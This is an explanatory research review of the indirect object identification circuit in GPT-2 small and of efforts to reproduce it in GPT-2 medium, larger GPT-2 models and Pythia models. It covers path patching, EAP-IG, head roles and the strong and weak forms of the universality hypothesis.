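# Reproducing the indirect object identification circuit in other models, at other sizes and during training

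## The original circuit and what counts as reproducing it

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how language models work. The model reads a sentence in which one name appears twice and another once, and has to continue with the name that appeared once. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, which is a subset of the model's internal components together with the connections between them. This circuit has 26 components. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks.

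The original circuit was found in one small model, GPT-2 small, and other models may do the task differently. Researchers have since looked for the circuit in larger models, in models from other developers, in copies saved partway through training, and again in GPT-2 small with other methods. Judging their results requires a fairly exact description of the original circuit. It also requires specifying what "the same circuit" means, because people use the phrase for several claims of very different strength.

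### The task and its measure

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens in an IOI prompt have labels. IO is the indirect object, the name that occurs once ("Mary"). S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject, the repeated name ("John"). END is the last token of the prompt ("to"), where the model predicts the next token.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. The repeated name comes first in half of the patterns ("John and Mary ... John") and second in the other half ("Mary and John ... John"), so a model cannot succeed by always picking the name in one position.

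The model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. A difference of *d* makes the correct name e^*d* times as probable as the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which on a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of cases. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it can be large even when a third word is more probable than both. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 0.49.

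### What an attention head reads and writes

GPT-2 is a transformer, like most current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. At END, the model converts the final vector into logits.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of 12 layers. Researchers write them as layer and head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. A head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the key's token gets. The head also computes a value from each of these tokens' vectors, averages the values weighted by attention, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current token's vector.

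The query and key determine which positions a head reads from, and the value determines what information it takes from them. An earlier head can influence a later one through any of these three inputs. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the heads because the model's other main components, the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each token's vector separately and cannot move a name from one position to another.

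### The circuit in order of computation

In outline the algorithm is to find the name that occurs twice, rule it out, and copy the one that remains.

| Class | Heads in GPT-2 small | Attention runs from ... to |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 to S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 to S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 to the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END to S2 |
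| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END to IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END to a name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END to IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head |

These add up to 26 heads. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop and ICLR 2023 abstracts of *Interpretability in the Wild* both give 28 heads in the same 7 classes. Neither abstract lists the individual heads, so the list of 26 is the one to compare other models with.

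The circuit starts at the second "John" (S2), where duplicate token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" (S1) and, Wang and colleagues hypothesize, copy its position. A parallel route has two steps. Previous token heads such as 4.11 record the preceding token in the vector of the word after S1, here "and". Induction heads such as 5.5 then attend from S2 to "and", because its vector records that "John" came before it. Elsewhere, induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the score of B after A B ... A. In the IOI circuit their output is used to locate S1, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how.

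S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 carry the result to the end of the sentence. They attend from END to S2, with an average attention of 0.51, and what they write there turns the name movers away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found two signals in that output, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of S1. They separated them by replacing the four heads' output with output from prompts in which only one signal had changed. Scrambling the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position signal took it to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". Across all the combinations the logit difference came close to

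$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok},$$

where *S_pos* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *S_tok* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity.

In the last step, name mover heads such as 9.9 attend from END to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to. Two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower that score instead. Wang and colleagues named these negative name mover heads; some later papers use the term "copy suppression heads" for heads with the same behaviour.

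Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers by accident. To check that they had missed nothing, they knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and the negative heads reduced the logit difference less than before (10.7 even began to increase it). Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours S1, and one attends to S2 and writes negatively. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses, but they did not test this. Because other heads can compensate, anyone who removes heads one at a time in another model can easily conclude wrongly that an important head does nothing.

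### How firm the original is

Knocking out, or ablating, a head here meant replacing its output with its average over similar prompts in which no name repeats. The choice of replacement is a known source of variation between studies. With every head outside the circuit knocked out, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference. This figure, the circuit's faithfulness, doesn't establish which heads belong in the circuit, though people often quote it as if it did. A smaller version with 13 heads scored about as well, even though it left out the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads.

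Wang and colleagues also required the circuit to be complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave the two with similar logit differences. The circuit passed this test when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit diagram also contains only attention heads, although knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference.

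The adversarial test is more encouraging. If the model works by ruling out whichever name repeats, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases. With "John had a good day" in the same place, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that such examples could have been found without knowing the circuit.

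The core of the circuit has decent support, but its exact boundary is unclear. A replication that recovers duplicate detection, S-inhibition and name moving is therefore nearly complete, even if it differs on whether to include the eighth backup head.

### Path patching

The method behind most of these findings is path patching, which measures how much one component matters to another through the direct connection between them. It needs two prompts. One is an ordinary IOI prompt. The other comes from the same template but has three different names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", so that there is no repeated name to detect. The researcher picks a sender, which is a single head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of some later heads or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Four runs of the model follow,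 or "forward passes":

1. Run the altered prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its output from the second pass, except the sender, which gets its output from the first pass. MLPs recompute as usual. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt once more, put the recorded input into the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with the model's normal one.

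In the third pass, all the other heads stay frozen, so the change in the sender can reach the receiver directly along the residual stream or through the MLPs in between, but not through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sender is an S-inhibition head and the receiver is the query of a name mover. The name mover normally puts 0.70 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.10 on "John", and the logit difference is 5 times the gap between them, or 5 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 3.0. The altered prompt has no repeated name, so the sender's output on it lacks the signal that reduces attention to "John". Patching in that output makes the recorded query less selective, and in the fourth pass the attention is 0.50 on "Mary" and 0.26 on "John". The logit difference falls to 5 × (0.50 − 0.26) = 1.2. The patch has removed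 1.8 of 3.0, or 60%, and the researcher concludes that this connection matters a good deal. If the logit difference had risen to 3.4, the sender would have been working against the correct answer. These percentages need not add up to 100% across heads, because components interact and back each other up, so patching another head might also remove 60%.

Wang and colleagues applied path patching from the output backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching the name movers lowered the logit difference and patching the negative name movers raised it. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention towards S1. With the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, they found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Finally, they used the induction heads' keys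 at the token after S1 as the receiver and found the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

The procedure shows no effect for a head that gives the same output on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. The two prompts above share the words "gave a drink to", so a head that only recognises that a person should come next would not show up. The circuit therefore describes how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names, and a study that uses a different altered prompt may correctly find a different set of heads.

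### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. No two brains match cell for cell, so they compare brains by function, wiring, location and development. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applies this approach to language models and proposes five axes on which circuits might correspond: function, position, development, relations to other components, and configuration, meaning the region of weight space that a component occupies. Configuration has seen little use so far, and in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott knew of no work that had tested it even for induction heads. For IOI, function is worth splitting into the model's behaviour and the roles of its components, because a model might complete the sentence correctly without any name movers. With configuration left out, the criteria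 are behaviour, roles, connections, position and time.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to check, but also the weakest. A positive logit difference on the templates shows that a model can do the task, but not how it does it. The adversarial sentences are a somewhat more informative test, because a model that fails on them in the same way as GPT-2 small probably also relies on duplicate detection.

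Reproducing the roles means finding heads that do what the name movers, S-inhibition heads and other heads in the original circuit do. A head's attention pattern alone is weak evidence that it plays one of these roles. For example, the induction heads in GPT-2 small have the standard induction pattern but serve another purpose in the circuit. To make a convincing case, researchers also need to remove or patch the head and check whether the answer changes in the expected direction.

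Two models could contain the same types of heads but connect them differently. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, and duplicate token heads act on the S-inhibition heads' values. Only a method that tests connections, such as path patching or the faster gradient-based estimate EAP-IG, can show whether another model has the same ones. Of the five senses, this one is closest to what most people mean by a circuit, and it takes the most work.

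Trott found that previous token heads form at a similar time across training runs, but not always in the same layer. He measured how much attention each head pays to the preceding token in Pythia, a family of openly released models with saved training checkpoints, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case. The training curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of models of different sizes at 0.95. The layer was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Trott measured attention patterns, not causal effects, and previous token heads are among the simplest heads, so the regular timing may not extend to more complex behavior such as S-inhibition.

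### Why the head numbers do not carry over

None of the five senses asks for head 9.9 to be a name mover in another model. The reason is in the formula for an attention layer. Leaving out the mask that hides later tokens, a layer with *h* heads computes

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i},$$

where *X* holds the token vectors, the four *W* matrices produce head *i*'s queries, keys, values and output, and *d_h* is the size of a head. The heads enter only as terms of a sum. Swap the matrices of heads 6 and 9 and, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) spells out, the layer computes exactly what it did before. Which slot ends up with which job depends on the random numbers at the start of training.

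Comparing the weights directly doesn't help much either. Multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and its key matrix by the inverse transpose leaves the attention unchanged, so two heads can compute the same thing with very different weights. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), what a head does depends only on the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its value and output matrices.

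The order of heads is arbitrary only within a layer. A head in layer 9 takes its input from earlier layers, and moving it to layer 2 would change that input, so it makes sense to compare depth across models. Head numbers can also be compared directly when someone reanalyses GPT-2 small, because the weights are the same. If a method fails to pick out head 9.9 there, its result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding about that particular head.

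### Weak and strong universality

The search for the circuit in other models is motivated by a hypothesis that predates the IOI work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They were studying image-recognition networks, where they kept finding neurons that detect curves, and they presented the claim as speculative. Olsson and colleagues (2022) extended it to attention heads in language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

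Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. The weak form holds that models share underlying principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They tested both on small networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the reorderings of five objects. Every network they examined used the same general method of turning the two elements into matrices, multiplying them, and comparing the product with each possible answer. But a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks trained with different random seeds differed in which sets they used, how many, and in what order they learned them. They took this as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

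It is unclear how far this applies to IOI. The mathematics of groups guarantees that their networks' task had several equally good solutions, but nobody has shown that the same is true for a language model picking between two names. For IOI, weak universality would mean that other models also detect the duplicate and suppress it, perhaps with different kinds of heads or different connections. Strong universality would require the same roles with the same connections. Results can also fall between the two. For instance, Tigges and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that algorithms and types of component tend to recur across model sizes while the size of the circuit fluctuates.

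*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of computer code, argues more generally that "are circuits universal?" combines separate questions. The concepts for which models developed circuitry carried over between the two models it compared, but the depth of the processing and the way it built up over the layers did not. A comparison of only two models cannot show what caused the difference.

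If the strong form holds, a detailed analysis of GPT-2 small is a good guide to models that nobody has analyzed. If only the weak form holds, then, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to the next, and researchers would have to repeat much of the work for each model.

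## GPT-2 medium: the path-patching analysis repeated on a larger model

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) contains the closest repetition of the original analysis. The paper tests whether a language model uses the same attention heads for two tasks that look unrelated. GPT-2 small did badly on the second task, so the researchers switched to GPT-2 medium, the next size up in the same family, and first had to find the IOI circuit there. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so they had 384 heads to search, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

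They reported that the circuit replicates and that "all of the components described in that work are active" in the larger model. Their experiments support this for the main steps, but they did not report testing all seven classes of head. They also found one head that does nearly the opposite of what heads of the same name do in GPT-2 small.

### Prompts and patching

Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 prompts. In a typical prompt, Matthew and Robert have fun at a school, and the text ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the next word should be "Matthew". GPT-2 medium scored the correct name above the repeated one on every prompt. The researchers closely followed the original four-pass procedure, patching only paths between attention heads or from a head to the logits, and letting the MLPs recompute.

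Merullo and colleagues seem to have altered their prompts differently from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which used three different names so that none repeated. In the example Merullo and colleagues give, the altered prompt ends "Matthew gave a ring to", so the other name repeats and the right answer becomes "Robert". They also define their measure as the logit difference between the answers to the two prompts, which only makes sense if the altered prompt has an answer, so they probably used swapped names throughout.

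Patching a head from a three-name prompt removes its information about which name repeats, while patching it from a swapped prompt replaces that information with the wrong name. In GPT-2 small, the formula for the S-inhibition signals gives a logit difference of 3.30 with both signals intact and −3.30 with both inverted. Swapped prompts should therefore tend to produce larger effects, so the percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable. Swapping also hides any head that detects only that some name has repeated, not which one.

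### The three rounds

In the first round, Merullo and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits at END. Many heads in the last third of the model contributed by copying, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The researchers call these "mover heads" rather than "name mover heads" because they later show that the heads also copy other words. To check for copying, they compared each head's output with the embedding of the name it attended to, the vector that represents that name in the model. The more a head attended to the correct name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's embedding.

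In the second round, the receivers were the queries of the strongest name movers, which Merullo and colleagues list as 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15. Head 18.5 is missing from this list, although they elsewhere count it among the three most important movers for IOI. The omission probably matters little, since they tried different subsets of the movers and saw no noticeable change. The three heads with the largest effect on the queries are the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 medium. Two are 12.3 and 13.4. The third is 13.13 in the main text and the attention plots, but 13.14 in the account of the path patching. 13.13 is more likely correct, because the plots come from the head's own activity and the later intervention also uses 13.13.

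Of these three heads, only 12.3 writes against the direction of whichever name it attends to. It can therefore lower that name's score directly, as well as influencing the name movers.

In the third round, the researchers patched paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found induction heads and duplicate token heads, as in GPT-2 small. They confirmed these labels in a separate test on random sequences of tokens that repeat. Random text has no meaning or grammar, so a head that attends to the earlier copy of a token, or to the token after it, must be responding to the repetition. Induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 contribute significantly to IOI.

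| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 (or 13.14) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Found; 6.4 is one in the Colored Objects circuit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10, which lower the correct name | 19.1, which lowers the repeated name |
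| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | No result reported |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads | No result reported |

The steps occur in the same order in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, but only at roughly the same relative depths. The S-inhibition heads are about halfway through GPT-2 medium and somewhat later in GPT-2 small. The first name movers in GPT-2 medium appear at a relative depth where GPT-2 small still has S-inhibition heads.

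This is good evidence for two of the original connections, from S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries and from duplicate detection to the S-inhibition heads' values. Merullo and colleagues did not repeat the further round of the original analysis that traced the induction heads' keys back to the previous token heads. They also reported no experiment that knocks out the name movers to see whether backups take over, and no faithfulness score for the whole circuit. Some of the many movers in GPT-2 medium may be equivalent to backup heads that are always active, but these results don't test that.

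### Head 19.1

The most important head in the first round was 19.1. Unlike an ordinary name mover, it attends to S2 and lowers the score of the name there, which helps because that name is the wrong answer.

Head 19.1 shares a label with the negative name movers of GPT-2 small because they all lower the score of the name they attend to. But 19.1 lowers the wrong name, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small lower the correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct name, "Matthew", has a score of 15 and "Robert" has 12, a logit difference of 3. Lowering "Matthew" by 1 cuts the difference to 2, and lowering "Robert" by 1 raises it to 4. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads in GPT-2 small make the model less confident to reduce its loss when it is wrong, but that explanation does not fit a head that lowers the wrong name.

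Merullo and colleagues then patched paths into the queries of 19.1 to see why it attends to a different position than the name movers do. The heads that mattered most were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, most of which are not S-inhibition heads. Besides the route through the S-inhibition heads, GPT-2 medium therefore seems to have a second route to the answer, in which some other signal directs 19.1 to "Robert" and 19.1 itself lowers that name's logit.

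The second route is much less well understood. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 had no obvious attention pattern. Merullo and colleagues report that head 18.9 tends to attend to colour words, but these come from their other task, so this tendency explains little about the head's role in IOI. They suggest that greater size may let the model control its two kinds of mover separately, but one larger model can't establish this, and they note that it needs further work.

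GPT-2 medium also has heads that work against the correct name, so the helpful head 19.1 is an addition to the kind of harmful heads found in GPT-2 small, not a replacement for them. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, looked for the same mechanism in GPT-2 medium. In copy suppression, a later head attends to a word in the prompt that earlier layers already predict, and lowers that word's score. The two clearest cases in GPT-2 medium were among its three most harmful heads on IOI. Head 19.1 may not be a copy suppression head in the strict sense, because a head that suppresses the leading prediction should attend to "Matthew", which the name movers have been raising for several layers by layer 19.

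### The same heads on a different task

Merullo and colleagues used a second task, Colored Objects, to test whether the roles they had assigned on IOI also apply to other text. Each prompt lists three coloured things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. The researchers built 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of object and 8 colours, and for path patching they made a variant of each prompt that asks about a different object.

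GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours offered, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Guessing among the three would be right 33% of the time.

The circuit Merullo and colleagues found starts with duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect that "pencil" in the question occurred before. It ends with name movers, which here copy colours. In the middle, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which they call content gatherers, replace the S-inhibition heads. Content gatherers attend from the end of the prompt to the question and signal to the name movers which tokens to attend to. They contrast these with the S-inhibition heads, which signal which tokens to ignore. When they blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from those layers left it at 49.9%.

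To measure the overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads between them and share 25, or 78%. The three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 are only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers are only in the Colored Objects circuit. This implies that the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit has 28. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

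Random sets are an easy comparison to beat, since any two tasks might depend on a few generally useful heads. Two further tasks give a better one. In the first, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible number. Of the 18 components in that circuit, Merullo and colleagues count 3 that also serve IOI, all of them induction heads. They divided by the size of one circuit here and by the union of both circuits before, which makes the figures hard to compare. On the union measure, 3 shared components would be about 7%, against 78% for Colored Objects. (Head 14.14 is also in the number circuit, and they do not count it as shared with IOI although they had used it as an IOI name mover. Including it would barely change the result.)

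The second extra task was naming capital cities. Its circuit had 16 components, seven of which were mover heads. Four of the 16 were also in the circuits for both main tasks, and all four were mover heads. The name movers therefore seem to be general copying heads that serve many tasks, so finding them in the circuit for a new task is weak evidence that the model solves that task the way it solves IOI.

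Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, make this point more strongly. They object that studies of circuit reuse, including this one, treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, when every task might need those components. They used the gradient-based method EAP-IG to extract circuits for six tasks in five newer models, and found that the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on the same union measure. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit.

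Unlike those of Merullo and colleagues, however, their circuits include whole MLP blocks, which account for most of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. The GPT-2 medium comparison counted attention heads for the two main tasks, and its overlap was far lower on the two unrelated ones. The objection still shows that a percentage of shared heads cannot settle whether two tasks use the same algorithm, though an intervention can provide stronger evidence.

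### Repairing the circuit

On Colored Objects, the S-inhibition heads were active but did not help. They spread their attention over the colours without favouring the wrong ones, and replacing their output improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Head 19.1 attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is inactive, and accounted for only about 1% of the logit difference.

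To make heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 do on colours what they do on names, Merullo and colleagues overrode their attention at the end of each prompt, putting half of it on each of the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Overriding only 19.1 gave 78.1% accuracy, and overriding only the other three, the S-inhibition heads, gave 81.5%.

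The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to point the heads at them. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was almost bound to help. Head 12.3 also lowers scores directly, as it does on IOI, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the improvement.

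The effect on the name movers is more telling. If the S-inhibition heads play the same role as in IOI, the name movers should attend less to the wrong colours after the intervention. Their attention to those colours did fall, by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The researchers measured this on the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, so the change does not come merely from adding easier cases. Among the heads they did not intervene on, those with a larger original effect on the logits tended to gain more from the intervention (rank correlation 0.69).

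The intervention tested the prediction that, in text with no people in it and no repeated answer, the name movers will attend less to a word if 13.4 and its partners attend to it. The prediction held, which supports both the role of the S-inhibition heads and their connection to the name movers. A list of matching heads could not have provided this evidence, because it would show only that 13.4 had a large effect on IOI prompts and attended to the expected name. A useful further control would force the same attention on heads outside the circuit from the same layers, to show how much of the effect is specific to these three.

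The experiment shows what the heads can do when someone sets their attention by hand, but not that GPT-2 medium uses them this way on Colored Objects. The unmodified runs indicate that it doesn't. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model identifies the object the question is about too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so there are few layers in which one group's output can affect the other.

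A later paper by the same researchers looks at what passes between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, this time mainly in GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, started from a score for how strongly the output of one weight matrix feeds into another:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Applied to whole heads, the score was too noisy to identify the known connections. They then split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which can write along only one direction. In head 8.6, one part scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to name mover 9.9, and the other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant part.

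Deleting the dominant part from one head generally cut head 9.9's preference for attending to the correct name over S1 by 7 to 14%, but deleting it from head 7.3 made little difference. The signal along these directions depended on which of the two names came first in the sentence, much like the position signal in the original analysis. Computing the score doesn't require running the model, so using it as a second check on the connections in GPT-2 medium would take fairly little compute.

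### Larger siblings, and the limits of one family

Merullo and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, but only of the direct paths to the logits. For each model, they compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large, all of them movers, and none in GPT-2 XL. However, when they examined GPT-2 XL's IOI heads on both tasks, four behaved as movers and one as a negative mover on each task. Larger models have more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may rely on different heads with the same function. An overlap count like the 78% for GPT-2 medium can therefore fall even when the steps stay the same. These results extend the finding of a final copying step to the two larger models, but they don't show whether duplicate detection and S-inhibition come before it.

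OpenAI trained all four models on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture. If GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium have similar circuits, it could be because the task favours this solution in almost any transformer, or because of something peculiar to how OpenAI trained this family. Each size also has only one trained copy, so this comparison can't show whether 19.1 reflects the larger size or the random initialization of GPT-2 medium's training run.

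Such peculiarities are plausible. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected had produced the backup heads. It also has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end. The Pythia models have neither, and *Copy Suppression* reports weaker copy suppression in them.

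## Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman concluded that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all run much the same algorithm, with the main steps of the one in GPT-2 small. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the Pythia models on different text and with a somewhat different design, which suggests that the IOI circuit does not come from something peculiar to how OpenAI trained GPT-2. The evidence is strongest for the last step, in which late heads raise or lower the scores of the names. It is weakest for how the models detect the repeated name, because the researchers used a loose rule to recognise the heads involved.

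Different sizes got different tests:

| Pythia size | Learns IOI | EAP-IG circuit | Head roles tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | No | Yes | No |
| 160M to 2.8B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6.9B and 12B | Yes | No | No |

All the models except 70M ended training with about the same performance on the task. The circuit analysis excluded the two largest models because they required too much compute.

### Finding the circuit quickly

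Tigges and colleagues wanted a circuit for each of the 154 checkpoints of every Pythia model they studied. They considered patching-based searches more accurate than gradient-based ones but too slow, because the number of forward passes grows with the size of the model. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. If query, key and value inputs count separately, there are 28,512 possible connections between its heads. Patching each connection at all 154 checkpoints would take about 4.4 million runs over the full set of prompts, not counting the MLPs or any larger model.

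The researchers therefore split the work. EAP-IG searched the whole model for important connections, and path patching then tested what particular heads do.

EAP-IG estimates how much the model's performance would change if one connection carried its signal from a corrupted prompt instead of the original. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

$$s(u\to v)=(a'_u-a_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{v}L\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right),$$

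where *a_u* and *a'_u* are the outputs of *u* on the original and the corrupted prompt, and *L* is the measure of performance. The gradient ∇*_v L* gives the sensitivity of *L* to a small change in the input of *v*. A single gradient can mislead. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in its input has almost no effect, although a large one might. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over *m* points between the corrupted prompt's token vectors, *x'*, and the original's, *x*. One backward pass yields the gradients for every component at once, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the model.

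The study used 70 IOI prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator. Larger sets did not give significantly better results, and 70 prompts fitted more easily into memory. The corrupted prompts swap the names, as the corrupted prompts for GPT-2 medium seem to have done.

After scoring the connections, the researchers looked for the smallest set of top-ranked ones that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while every other connection carried signals from the corrupted prompts. They used a binary search over sizes from one connection to 5% of the model's connections. This search is guaranteed to find the smallest passing set only if adding connections never makes a circuit worse. However, the ranking ignores whether a connection helps or hurts performance, so some additions may well make a circuit worse.

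Wang and colleagues measured the original circuit's 87% faithfulness by replacing the outputs of the other heads with averages. In the Pythia test, the outputs of the rest of the model favor the wrong name, which is harder for a circuit to overcome. The 80% threshold therefore isn't comparable with the 87% figure. A circuit can also pass the Pythia test and still lack relevant components. Tigges and colleagues report no equivalent of the original completeness test, which they describe as complex and computationally expensive.

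### Rules for classifying the heads

EAP-IG ranks connections but does not show what a head does, so Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output in three rounds of path patching, as in GPT-2 small. They assigned a head a role only if it passed a test for that role.

The first round measured each head's direct effect on the logits. A head counted as a name mover if its copy score was above 10%. To compute the score, the researchers took the model's vector for a name after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. These logits show what the head would write if it attended entirely to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens.

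A head with a copy suppression score above 10% counted as a copy suppression head. This score comes from *Copy Suppression*, and it measures how much of a head's activity on ordinary web text is copy suppression. The researchers strip the head down to that one behaviour. They keep only the part of its output that lowers the score of a token it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts at that point. They replace the rest with an average. The score is

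$$1-\frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{average}}},$$

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions move, first with the stripped-down head and then with the whole head replaced by its average output. If the stripped-down head leaves the predictions unchanged, the score is 100%.

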